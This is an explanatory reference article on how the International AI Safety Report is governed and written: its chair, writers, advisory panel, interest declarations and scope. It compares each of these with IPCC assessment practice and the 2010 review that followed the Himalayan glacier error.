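# How the International AI Safety Report is produced, and how far it meets the standard of climate assessment

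## What the Report is, and what makes a scientific assessment credible

The International AI Safety Report synthesises existing research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and which techniques might reduce those risks. The UK government commissioned it in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About thirty governments and a few international organisations nominate experts to advise on it. The Report contains no new experiments and makes no policy recommendations. Works of this kind are called scientific assessments, and the best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments.

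*Climate change assessments* (2010), by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, defines an assessment as a process in which independent experts review and synthesise the available knowledge that policymakers need for their decisions. It emphasises the role of judgement. Someone writing a literature review can just list what each study found, but assessors have to reach conclusions, such as a best estimate of how far temperatures will rise over a given period. They also have to decide which rival views to mention and how much weight to give each one.

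Most readers of an assessment cannot check that judgement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the Report's latest full edition, write that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An official who reads this cannot rerun the tests and probably could not tell whether they were good, but can ask who wrote the passage, who reviewed it and what happened to the objections. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, call this judging credibility "by proxy". People who cannot evaluate the information look at the process behind it, the experts who took part and the past record of the organisations involved.

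### Origin, editions and the people involved

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A week earlier Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had proposed a global expert panel that would publish a report on the state of AI science. On the second day of the summit, the countries present agreed to support one. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which records the agreement, lists the European Union and 29 countries, including China and the United States. It says the report would summarise the best existing research on "frontier" AI, the most capable models of the day, and identify priorities for further research, but would not make policy recommendations.

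The name has changed twice. The "State of the Science" report became the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety in February 2024, and by January 2025 it was the International AI Safety Report. The editions so far are these:

- 17 May 2024: the interim report, with 75 contributors, for the summit in Seoul.
- 29 January 2025: the first full report, with 96 contributors, for the summit in Paris.
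- October and November 2025: two key updates, which are short publications on a single theme.
- February 2026: the second full report, with over 100 contributors, for the summit in India.

The figure of 96 comes from Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*; the abstract of the same edition gives 100, as does the UK government's web page for *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). This difference matters less than the fact that both figures include the government nominees who advised on the report as well as the people who wrote it. The writing team for the 2026 report had a little over 30 members, so a reader who takes "over 100 experts" as the number of authors will overestimate it about threefold.

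A Chair and four groups produce the Report. The Chair, Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, has the final say on scope, writers and wording. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which advises him. He appoints the researchers in the writing group, who draft the text, and the senior advisers, established researchers who guide the drafting and review the result. The Secretariat, based at the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, handles administration.

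### The IPCC as a standard of comparison

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, which agree on the scope and outline of each assessment, elect the scientists who lead it, nominate authors and comment on drafts. Volunteer scientists write the assessments in three Working Groups, one on the physical climate, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on ways of limiting climate change. The IPCC had 194 member governments and more than a thousand volunteer scientists when the InterAcademy Council examined it in 2010.

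Outside experts comment on the first complete draft, and the lead authors revise it. Those experts then comment on the second draft, as do governments. The drafts of the Fourth Assessment Report (2007) received about 90,000 comments. Each chapter has two or more Review Editors, who check that the authors deal properly with the comments. The lead authors make the final decisions on their own chapters, but member governments must approve each volume's short Summary for Policymakers line by line.

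The people who set up the Report invited comparison with the IPCC, which is a reason to hold even a young publication on AI to this standard. Sunak told the Bletchley summit that the way the IPCC was set up had inspired the idea, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the press release that announced the Report's rules, traces them to best practice in similar initiatives "such as those of the IPCC". Bengio also describes the project as inspired by the IPCC in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.

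None of them promised a copy of the IPCC, though. The IPCC had worked for more than twenty years and finished four assessments before the 2010 review. The Report has had two full editions, and it has to be ready for summits held a year or less apart, on a technology that changes between drafts. Comparing their formal procedures, such as the number of review rounds, would mostly measure size and age. It is more useful to ask whether each IPCC practice helps readers trust the assessment, and whether the Report achieves the same thing in another way.

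### What makes people trust an assessment

Cash and colleagues studied why decision makers act on some scientific advice and ignore the rest, using cases from water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. They argue that influential advice was credible, salient and legitimate. Advice is credible if its audience regards it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is salient if it arrives in time and bears on a choice the audience faces. It is legitimate if the audience regards the process behind it as unbiased and fair to the views and interests of the people it affects.

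Doing well on two of these does not make up for failing on the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment answered questions that the parties to the biodiversity convention had little interest in, and they largely ignored it. The IPCC had trouble with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries began to question how few of their scientists were taking part. The journal article that followed, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), reaches the same conclusion, that efforts to put science to use work better when they raise all three attributes at once. The article draws on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on volcano warnings.

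This evidence has two limits that matter for AI. First, the cases come from the environment and agriculture, where users can often find out within a season or two whether the forecasters were right. Few of the more serious claims about AI risk can be tested this way. Second, all three attributes are perceptions, so an assessment can seem credible and still be wrong. Cash and colleagues say that different audiences judge the attributes differently, and that people more readily find a source credible when others already do.

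### The glacier error and the review of 2010

The IPCC's best-known mistake shows how this can happen even under an elaborate procedure. In the 2007 assessment, Working Group II wrote that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. The next sentence contradicted this, since it gave the glaciers an area of 100,000 square kilometres in 2035. The claim came from a 2005 publication by the conservation organisation WWF that had not been peer-reviewed by a journal. Critics found the error in early 2010, when climate scientists were already facing a controversy over leaked e-mails.

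In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the chair of the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review of the IPCC's procedures. The Council appointed a committee of twelve under Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton University. The committee gathered views from more than 400 people and finished in about four months. It did not assess the climate science.

The IPCC keeps every review comment with the authors' reply, so the committee could trace what had gone wrong with the claim about the glaciers. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticized it. On the second draft, one reviewer pointed out the contradiction. The authors wrote "Missed to clarify this one" and left the text unchanged. Another reviewer doubted that the claim held for the large glaciers of the Karakoram, in the western Himalaya, and cited research suggesting they were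 growing. The authors replied that they couldn't get hold of the research. The Indian government, commenting on the draft summary, called the conclusion very drastic and asked the authors to add a reference or delete it. The authors then shortened and reworded the summary but left the claim in the chapter.

So the reviewers had done their work, but the authors did not follow up their comments and the Review Editors did not ensure that they did. This is a reason not to rely on rounds of review alone, and to keep the review record, because without it nobody outside could have located the fault. The committee judged the IPCC process successful overall but proposed changes to nearly every part of it, including clear criteria for choosing authors, firmer enforcement of the rules on sources, more consistent language for uncertainty and quicker answers to reports of error.

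### Ten credibility markers

A credibility marker here means a procedural feature that lets an outsider judge an assessment without redoing the science. The ten markers below draw on Cash and colleagues and the InterAcademy Council, but neither offers a checklist, so the selection is this reference's own. Someone else might split one marker or add another.

1. Written public rules. Readers can then compare what the organisers did with what they undertook to do. The 2010 committee found that even scientists and officials who took part in IPCC assessments understood several stages of the process poorly.
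2. Balanced selection of people. In 2010 the IPCC had no formal criteria for choosing authors. Some scientists from developing countries felt that their governments gave politics more weight than qualifications when they made nominations.
3. Declared interests. Cash and colleagues observe that people discount findings if they believe that interests settled the result. A published declaration gives them something to check the suspicion against.
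4. Openly set scope. Whoever draws up the outline decides which questions get an answer at all, and the committee found this stage of the IPCC's work somewhat opaque to anyone who had not been in the room.
5. Traceable evidence. A reader should be able to follow a claim to its source and see what kind of source it is. In the IPCC's third assessment peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84 per cent of the references on the physical climate, but only 36 per cent of those on limiting climate change.
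6. Documented review. The glacier case is the argument for this one.
7. Calibrated uncertainty. Authors use fixed words for fixed degrees of confidence, and give their grounds. In the fourth assessment some IPCC authors attached "high confidence" to statements too vague for anyone to refute.
8. Recorded dissent. Authors tend to overweight their own views, and the committee heard complaints that lead authors left out views they disagreed with. It wanted them to document that they had considered the full range.
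9. A clear rule for who settles the text. Somebody has to have the last word, and readers should know who it is.
10. Correction of errors and continuity. Critics faulted the IPCC for slow and inadequate answers when people reported mistakes. Correction also takes an organisation that still exists when the complaint arrives, and one that lasts builds up a record against which people can judge it.

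These markers mostly concern what Cash and colleagues call credibility and legitimacy. Scope and timing also affect salience, but a highly relevant assessment can still deserve no trust. The markers should not be added up to a score out of ten, because they are not equally important. A missing declaration of interests may do little harm where the evidence is open to everyone, but a great deal where the assessment relies on what companies choose to disclose.

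The ninth marker requires only that the rule be clear, because independence from governments can conflict with acceptance by them. Cash and colleagues found that bringing decision makers into an assessment makes it more relevant to them, but can also make the science look tainted by politics. The IPCC accepts some of that risk by letting governments approve its summaries, in the hope that they will stand behind what they have approved. The Report's organisers favour independence. Governments nominate advisers, but the Chair decides, and the 2025 report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government that supported it. A reader who worries about political interference has reason to prefer this arrangement, but a diplomat who needs a text that other states have already accepted does not, and no change in procedure would fully satisfy both.

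### The first marker: the rules of February 2024

The Report's rules are set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), subtitled "principles and procedures", which has 33 numbered paragraphs. The government published it on 1 February 2024, three and a half months before the interim report. The government says the Chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed the rules. It announced the panel's members the same day, so any influence they had on the rules came before the public knew who they were.

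Nine of the paragraphs are principles. The process should be open, subject to government confidentiality and security classification. Reports should aim to cover the capabilities and risks of the systems in scope comprehensively. They should involve experts with a range of views, weigh the evidence impartially and acknowledge its limits. They should also be transparent about sources and contributors' interests, and make clear where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. Because the field moves fast, writers may cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed. The principles rule out policy recommendations.

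The remaining rules mainly assign responsibilities. The Chair has final authority over the scope, the composition of the writing group and the content, including the wording. The panel should meet at least twice while each report is being developed to give feedback on drafts. The Secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. The names of writers and senior advisers become public. If the panel cannot reach consensus, the Chair decides, and members who still disagree after seeing a near-final version may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

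This is enough to meet the first marker, because the rules are public, predate the first publication, and leave almost no doubt about who decides. An outsider can check a finished edition against several of them by seeing whether the names are there, whether the text recommends a policy, and whether any dissenting footnotes appear.

However, the rules give little detail about how the work is done. They mention only panel members as reviewers, although the organisers later consulted outside experts, companies and civil society groups too. They call for transparency about interests without specifying who must declare what, or where. They do not define a high-quality source or provide a scale for uncertainty. They do not require anyone to keep or publish review comments, and they include no procedure for correcting errors after publication or choosing the next Chair. On most of these matters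 the writers have a principle to follow but no procedure, which makes it hard for an outsider to say that they broke a rule.

The IPCC's procedures in 2010 were more detailed than the Report's, but they were not always followed. Lead authors who used a source without peer review had to assess its quality, provide a copy and have it marked in the reference list. The committee thought the rule adequate, but when it searched the fourth assessment it found few sources marked. A short set of rules that people follow may be more useful to readers than a long set that they neglect, so the later markers largely test whether the Report's organisers followed their own. However, paragraph 15 applies the rules on organisation and procedure only to the two iterations of the first report, the interim one and the one of January 2025, and so does not extend them to the 2026 report.

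## Choosing the chair, the writers and the advisory panel

Under the rules, Bengio appoints all the writers and senior advisers, so whether the contributors are balanced depends mainly on him, and to some extent on the officials who chose him and the staff who help him recruit.

### The Chair

The UK announced Bengio's appointment on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned him, according to the government's summary of the summit. The government explained that it did this as host, and its statement mentions no vote or other candidates. The IPCC's member governments, by contrast, elect the scientists who lead its assessments.

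The quick appointment left time to write the interim report, which came out six and a half months later. Thirty governments could easily have spent that long agreeing on a chair. Bengio also suited the job because he is one of the most respected researchers in the field and works at a university rather than an AI company. He already sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which may have made him easier for other governments to accept.

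The risk is that a single government picked the chair, who then picks almost everyone else, and that it picked someone it already knew. In October 2023 the UK government (2023) published a discussion paper on frontier AI for the summit. The outside experts who reviewed it included Bengio and three people who became senior advisers to the Report, Arvind Narayanan, Paul Christiano and John McDermid. By May 2024 Bengio also sat on the External Advisory Board of the UK's AI Safety Institute, alongside the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The UK government and the Report therefore drew on some of the same people from the start, though this doesn't show that Bengio shares the government's views.

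### The writers and the senior advisers

Under the UK government's rules, the Chair chooses writers with a range of backgrounds and expertise. He appoints the senior advisers on the same principles, which call for a breadth of views. The Secretariat handles recruitment and advises him on the composition of the writing group. The rules do not require an open call for applicants, a minimum number of writers from any region, or a published reason for an appointment.

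A researcher who wants to write for the IPCC must first be nominated, either by an observer organisation or by their country's focal point, the office that deals with the IPCC on the government's behalf. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, recommends going through the focal point. In Britain, researchers apply to the focal point, which nominates those who meet the selection criteria, according to the UK government's *Contributing to the IPCC*. The relevant IPCC Bureau, a committee elected by the member governments, then selects the writers.

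Governments thus influence the choice of IPCC authors twice, by nominating candidates and by electing the people who select among them. They have no such influence over the choice of the Report's writers, so the Report avoids a complaint that some scientists from developing countries made in 2010, that their governments nominated people for political reasons. But a researcher in any IPCC member country can find the nomination form and fill it in, whereas someone unknown to Bengio, his lead writers or the Secretariat has no obvious way to join the Report's writing group.

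The 96 contributors to the 2025 report were the Chair, 33 panel members, 32 senior advisers and 30 people who wrote the text or directed the writing. The writing team for the 2026 report had 33 members. Both editions list the writers' institutions but not their countries, so the table below assigns each writer to the country where the institution has its main office.

| Main office of the writer's institution | 2025 report | 2026 report |
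|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 11 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 2 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 0 |
| Independent or unclear | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 33 |

This count is rough, because an office address doesn't establish nationality and some of the smaller organisations have staff in several countries. American and British institutions supplied 21 of the 30 writers in 2025 and 22 of the 33 in 2026. Apart from the few whose institution is unclear, no writer in either edition worked in Africa, Latin America, India or the Middle East. The concentration partly reflects where people do research on general-purpose AI, but it could still weaken the Report's legitimacy somewhat, as a shortage of scientists from developing countries once did the IPCC's. Even before the first full edition,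 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, also published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), described the effort as having a "limited set of stakeholders" and proposed a successor with "greater global inclusion".

The senior advisers come from more places, and in 2025 they included researchers at institutions in Brazil, Chile, South Korea and China. They are also a more stable group than the writers. Of the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 report, 23 had advised on the 2025 report, while only 13 of the 33 writers had written for it. The two lead writers of 2026, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, were both new to the list of contributors. Sören Mindermann, the 2025 scientific lead, and Daniel Privitera, the 2025 lead writer, stayed on as advisers to the Chair while the team planned the new edition. This arrangement seems sensible,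 because new writers are less likely to defend old text and the advisers remember why it was included.

The rules call for a breadth of views, and people's views are harder to tally than where they work. But Bengio clearly appointed some people who disagree with him. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has been a senior adviser to all three editions, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor joined the writing group for the 2025 and 2026 reports. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that fear of superintelligence is a poor basis for policy. The senior advisers also include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned that humans could lose control of advanced AI.

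The group as a whole may lean towards concern about AI risks. Five of the 33 writers in 2026 came from Apollo Research, SaferAI, Forethought and the Centre for the Governance of AI, small organisations set up to study the risks or governance of advanced AI. People who choose such work probably take the risks more seriously than the average computer scientist. They also know the literature better, which is a good reason to appoint them. The change of topics may also have affected the mix. Emma Strubell, known for research on the energy language models use, wrote for the 2025 report but not for the 2026 report, which dropped environmental impacts.

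Being on the list also does not mean that a contributor had influence. Two prominent critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, are on it and so could object from the inside, but readers cannot tell from the list how often they did or how the Chair treated their objections. No edition reports what its contributors believe about the main risks, so outsiders have to guess how common each view was.

### The advisory panel

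Governments choose their own nominees to the panel, and the rules set no qualifications for them. The UK decided which governments could nominate someone, because the seats went to the countries it had invited to Bletchley Park. By 2025 the panel had members from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. Letting governments choose gives them a representative they trust, who can tell the Chair what officials need to know and explain the Report at home. The UK government expects panel members to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". But a government can also choose someone for loyalty or convenience, and nobody involved in the Report can refuse the nominee.

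To see what kind of people governments chose, one can sort the 33 members solely by the institution that Bengio lists beside each name in the 2025 report, regardless of who nominated the member or who funds the institution.

| Listed body | Members | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | 17 | Canada, France, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Kenya, Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom, United States |
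| Universities and research institutes | 10 | Australia, Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Rwanda, South Korea, Spain |
| Companies | 3 | Japan, Mexico, Philippines |
| International organisations | 3 | European Union, OECD, United Nations |

The rule puts Saif Khan, the American nominee, among the government bodies because he worked at the Department of Commerce, which housed the US AI Safety Institute. It puts Hiroaki Kitano among the companies because he worked at Sony, even though the Japanese government nominated him. Yi Zeng counts as a researcher because he worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, although the Chinese state runs it.

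Five members could be classed as working for government or not. Italy's Andrea Monti was listed under the University of Chieti-Pescara in the interim report but as a legal expert for an undersecretary in 2025. Haroon Sheikh of the Netherlands is a research fellow at a council that advises the Dutch government, and Oleksii Molchanovskyi chairs an expert committee on AI in Ukraine. Counting these three under research would reduce the number of members from government bodies to 14. Rwanda's Crystal Rugege and Indonesia's Hammam Riza lead national AI centres that could equally be treated as arms of government. Keeping the first three under government and adding these two would raise the number to 19. So about half the panel worked for governments, or between 42 and 58 per cent depending on how these five are classed.

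The panel therefore differs from a body of scientific peers. Many of its members are scientists, but an official may find it hard to endorse a finding that embarrasses a minister, or to reject one that helps. The panel has no vote, which limits the harm this pressure can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues stress that in 2026 it "provided technical feedback only".

Officials also change jobs, and by July 2025 four of the 33 seats had changed hands since the 2025 report. Australia and the Philippines had yet to fill theirs. Khan's seat had passed to Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department, but the 2026 report names no American nominee. The July list also gives South Korea's member, a professor at Seoul National University, the Nigerian member's job title, presumably through a copying error.

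### What contributors declare

The rules call for transparency about contributors' interests, but the contents lists of the interim, 2025 and 2026 reports have no section for declarations, and a short web search found none. The search did not cover the Report's own website, so declarations may exist there.

The contributor lists show where each writer and adviser works. They also note that three senior advisers contributed before taking up new jobs: Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute, Pascale Fung at Meta and Olubayo Adekanmbi at EqualyzAI. The organisers evidently thought readers might care about such moves. But readers can't learn about consulting fees, shares or research grants from an employer's name. A professor whose laboratory is funded by an AI company would appear under the university's name alone.

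The IPCC worked for 23 years before it adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in November 2011, a year after the InterAcademy Council's review. The current version, from the IPCC (2024), covers the IPCC's leaders, the main authors, the Review Editors and the professional staff of the Technical Support Units, which help each Working Group with its reports. It works in these steps:

1. Before taking up the role, a prospective author completes a disclosure form. Among other things, it asks about employment, consulting, research funding, investments, patents, testimony for companies, and who pays the author's travel costs.
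2. The Bureau of the Working Group examines the form before the author may start work. If it finds a conflict, it discusses with the author how to resolve it, for example by selling shares or staying out of certain decisions.
3. An author with a conflict that cannot be resolved has to leave, unless a special committee decides that the person's contribution is unique and the conflict is manageable. The committee must then make the conflict and its reasons public.
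4. Authors report changes in their interests every year.

The policy applies only to current interests. A pending application for a particular job counts as one, but the possibility of applying does not. This distinction matters for Christiano, Fung and Adekanmbi, because the notes about them give the order of events but not whether any of them was already negotiating for the new job while still advising on the Report. One question on a form would have settled this. There is no sign that anyone acted improperly.

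The IPCC also distinguishes a conflict of interest, where someone could gain directly and materially from an assessment's conclusions, from bias, which is a strongly held point of view. It addresses bias by putting people with different views on the same team.

This distinction helps with Bengio, who campaigns on the subject he assesses. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records his call for developers to demonstrate safety before they train and deploy AI systems, and he has made his own policy recommendations to the US Senate. By the IPCC's definition this is bias, which can be balanced by having enough critics on the team. His post at LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, is harder to classify, because such organisations may attract more donations when concern about AI grows. AAP's *Second Key Update of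 the International AI Safety Report released* gives his title there as Scientific Director. Bengio and colleagues list LawZero among his affiliations in the 2026 report, so he has at least disclosed it. But the list of contributors to the interim report does not include his seat on the AI Safety Institute's advisory board.

The IPCC's system also has a weakness, because outsiders usually cannot check what an author declared. The forms stay confidential apart from the exceptional cases in the third step, and the IPCC destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. Still, IPCC readers know that someone asked about interests and had the power to remove an author. The Report's rules promise transparency about interests, but its readers do not know whether anyone asked. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, raise a similar doubt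 about how the UN's new panel demonstrates its independence.

### Letting the companies in

In the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explained that he had excluded input from the private sector "to avoid conflicts of interest". The exclusion was not complete, because three governments had nominated people from companies to the panel. Besides the nomination of Kitano of Sony, Mexico nominated José Ramón López Portillo of Q Element, and the Philippines nominated Dominic Ligot of CirroLytix.

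In the same note Bengio announced that he would invite companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition because, he said, companies had driven most of the recent advances in AI and had published research on risks that the report already cited. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* argues more generally that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts of interest, and that those positions may be the source of the insight a study needs. This applies to AI more than to most fields, since only the developers have full access to their most advanced models. A company can tell the writers that they have misunderstood a test, but it can also try to persuade them that a worrying result is less serious than it looks.

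Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Eighteen reviewed the 2026 report. OpenAI was among them for the first time, but Zhipu, the only Chinese company to review the 2025 report, was not. Organisations seem to have taken part by invitation. The AI Forum New Zealand says it was one of only 80 organisations invited to contribute in 2025, and the acknowledgements list 33 of these as reviewers from industry or civil society. The 2026 report also lists 71 people as informal reviewers without giving their affiliations, so readers have to look up each one to find out who works for an AI company.

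Five of the civil society organisations that served as outside reviewers of the 2026 report also employed one of its writers, among them SaferAI, the Alan Turing Institute and the Carnegie Endowment. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and may be harmless, since colleagues often disagree. But the number of reviewing organisations overstates how many independent opinions the writers received.

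The rules support the claim that neither companies nor governments had control over the text. On its web page for the 2025 report, the UK government goes further and claims that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". That is too strong, because on the same page it praises the valuable input of industry leaders and says that the writers included feedback where needed, which is a kind of influence.

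The change doesn't put the Report below the IPCC's standard. The IPCC's policy does not cover expert reviewers, so a scientist at an oil company could comment on a draft without filling in a form. Keeping interested parties out of the writing is the more important safeguard. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggests a strict version, with a core committee that has no direct ties to industry or government and at most three experts with industry ties in each working group. Judging by the affiliations listed, the Report would meet the limits on industry ties, because neither full edition names a writer from a company that develops general-purpose AI. But this judgement rests only on affiliations, and the proposal concerns ties of every kind.

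### A Secretariat inside a testing institute

The Secretariat runs the Report from day to day, and its members come from two organisations. In 2025 eight came from the UK's AI Safety Institute and two from Mila, and in 2026 nine came from the renamed AI Security Institute and five from Mila. Their work is administrative, but some of it bears on the content. The Secretariat advises the Chair on whom to appoint and how to make the text suitable for policymakers, and it handles the panel's comments and the resulting edits.

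The AI Security Institute has a stake in some of the Report's findings because it tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In April 2024, for example, it tested publicly available models on cyberattacks, chemistry, biology and acting autonomously, and checked how well their safeguards held up. The Report has to judge how informative such tests are. A finding that they are unreliable would cast doubt on the institute's main activity, while a finding that governments lack the capacity to test models could help it argue for more funding. The institute also has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it needs their cooperation to test some models before release.

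The Report does not appear to be fully separate from the institute. In its progress report of May 2024, the AI Security Institute presented the interim report as the third of its "products", after its safety tests and its testing software. The interim report's acknowledgements thank the institute and other British organisations for their support, comments and feedback. The 2025 report's acknowledgements thank Geoffrey Irving, one of the institute's research directors, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had earlier advised the British Secretary of State on AI policy. The UK also has a seat on the panel, and its nominee in 2025 was the chief scientific adviser of the department that had commissioned the Report.

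Bengio answers this concern in his forewords to the interim report and the 2025 report, where he writes that it was important to him that the UK government agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists who wrote the text. The rules support him, since they give the final say to him rather than the Secretariat. The growing number of staff at Mila also makes the Report less dependent on British officials, but does less to reduce its dependence on Bengio, who founded Mila. Still, the promise of independence comes from Bengio and the UK government, whose relationship is in question. An outsider could check it only by comparing drafts from before and after the Secretariat handled them.

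Support staff at the IPCC sometimes do more than administration too. *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* describes a member of a Technical Support Unit who scheduled the work, assisted the chair and was also an author of the technical summary. But the IPCC's policy requires candidates for professional posts in these units to disclose their interests before they are appointed, and the Bureau reviews the forms. The Report's rules contain no equivalent requirement for the Secretariat.

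### Balanced selection and declared interests

The Report partly meets the marker for balanced selection. It includes a range of opinion, because prominent critics have helped to write and advise on it, and no government could veto them. Its writers are less balanced by geography, and the panel only partly makes up for this, since its members come from thirty countries but do not draft. The list of names can give some reassurance to an official who worries that the Report is the work of a single camp, but not to one in Nigeria or Indonesia who wants to know who wrote about conditions there. Publishing the criteria for choosing writers and letting people apply would help with both concerns and need not weaken the Chair's authority.

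Judging by its published editions, the Report does not meet the marker on declared interests. The principle has been in the rules since February 2024, but the editions give readers only affiliations. This matters more for AI than it might in other fields, because so much of the evidence comes from companies that also fund research and hire researchers. Fixing the problem would also take little work. For the 2026 report, the organisers would have needed forms from the Chair, 33 writers, 24 senior advisers and the 14 members of the Secretariat, 72 people in all.

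## Setting the scope: what the Report covers and what it leaves out

As Chair, Bengio chooses the topics as well as the people. The UK government's rules give him the final say on scope, with advice from the Expert Advisory Panel. They do not specify when the panel should see an outline, whether the outline should be published, or what reasons he must give for leaving a topic out.

The panel's influence on scope seems to have varied. In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanks its members for "initially shaping the report's scope" before they commented on the full draft. He also admits that the short time available forced difficult decisions about scope, and that many important issues were left out or only briefly covered. For the 2025 report, the writers could draw on reactions to the interim report from scientists, companies, civil society groups and policymakers. The 2026 report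 says that the panel gave only technical feedback. Taken literally, this would mean that its members had no say in the largest change of scope so far, but the statement may be there mainly to make clear that governments did not endorse the contents.

### The three limits

All three editions cover only general-purpose AI and concentrate on the most capable systems. The 2025 report counts a model as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks or if developers can adapt it to do so. Chatbots qualify, and so does AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, because its tasks within biology are varied enough. A program that ranks job applicants does not qualify unless it runs on a general-purpose model. The report could therefore cover one hiring tool and leave out another that treats applicants just as unfairly.

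The Report covers only general-purpose AI. Bengio explains that this kind of AI has advanced fastest and that researchers understand its risks less well than those of other AI. In the interim report he also cited a lack of time, but the writers kept the limit when they had longer. He accepts that more specialised AI can cause car crashes and give harmful medical advice, and he leaves military uses such as autonomous weapons to other forums. Regulators of cars and medical devices already study many of the harms from specialised AI, so readers probably lose less from this limit than it might seem.

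The second limit is that the Report assesses AI's risks and ways to reduce them, but doesn't give a full account of its benefits. The first two editions justify this on the grounds that people can enjoy AI's benefits safely only if someone manages its risks. That is a good reason to study risks, but it doesn't explain why the Report shouldn't cover the benefits as fully. Bengio and colleagues come closer to an explanation in 2026, writing that the governments at Bletchley Park started the Report because understanding the risks would let institutions respond in proportion to them. Companies also have a strong incentive to publicise the benefits themselves.

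Finally, the rules require the Report to be neutral on policy and to make no recommendations. Bengio writes that the 2025 report aims to be "highly relevant for AI policy, but not in any way prescriptive". He leaves it to policymakers to balance opportunities against risks and to decide how cautious to be when the evidence is ambiguous. Neutrality is also practical, because thirty governments with different policies would be unlikely to support a report that criticised some of those policies.

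At first the writers interpreted this limit strictly. The interim report discussed only technical ways of reducing risks, not policy interventions. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member of the panel, asked for future editions to include the range of regulatory approaches. The 2026 report partly does this. Its third chapter, called "Technical approaches to risk management" in 2025, is now "Risk management" and also covers institutions and society's ability to recover from harm.

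### What the 2026 report dropped

The chapter on managing risks became broader, but the chapter on the risks themselves narrowed, from thirteen sections on particular risks in the 2025 report to eight in the 2026 report. The table gives the length of each section, calculated from the page numbers in the two contents lists.

| Risk | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content, scams and other crime | 5 | 5 |
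| Manipulation | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 | 7 |
| Unreliable systems | 4 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Labour market | 9 | 5 |
| Human autonomy | no section | 7 |
| Bias | 8 | no section |
| Global divide in AI research and development | 4 | no section |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | 5 | no section |
| Environment | 11 | no section |
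| Privacy | 5 | no section |
| Copyright | 5 | no section |

The six topics that lost their sections had filled 38 of the 87 pages in 2025. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the two editions have different page designs and a topic without its own section may still come up elsewhere. The longest section of all in 2025 was on the environment. In May 2024 Bengio promised more detail on environmental effects in the next edition, and said he would also like more on the global divide. Both topics lost their sections in the edition after that.

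Bengio and colleagues describe the new focus as "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They add in a footnote that the 2025 report also addressed "issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The footnote does not mention market concentration or the global divide.

The International AI Safety Report gives several reasons for the change. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration emphasised that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. Governments also face what the Report calls an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to harm. The dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest, so the Report concentrates on those areas. It also aims to complement broader assessments, including those of the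 UN scientific panel.

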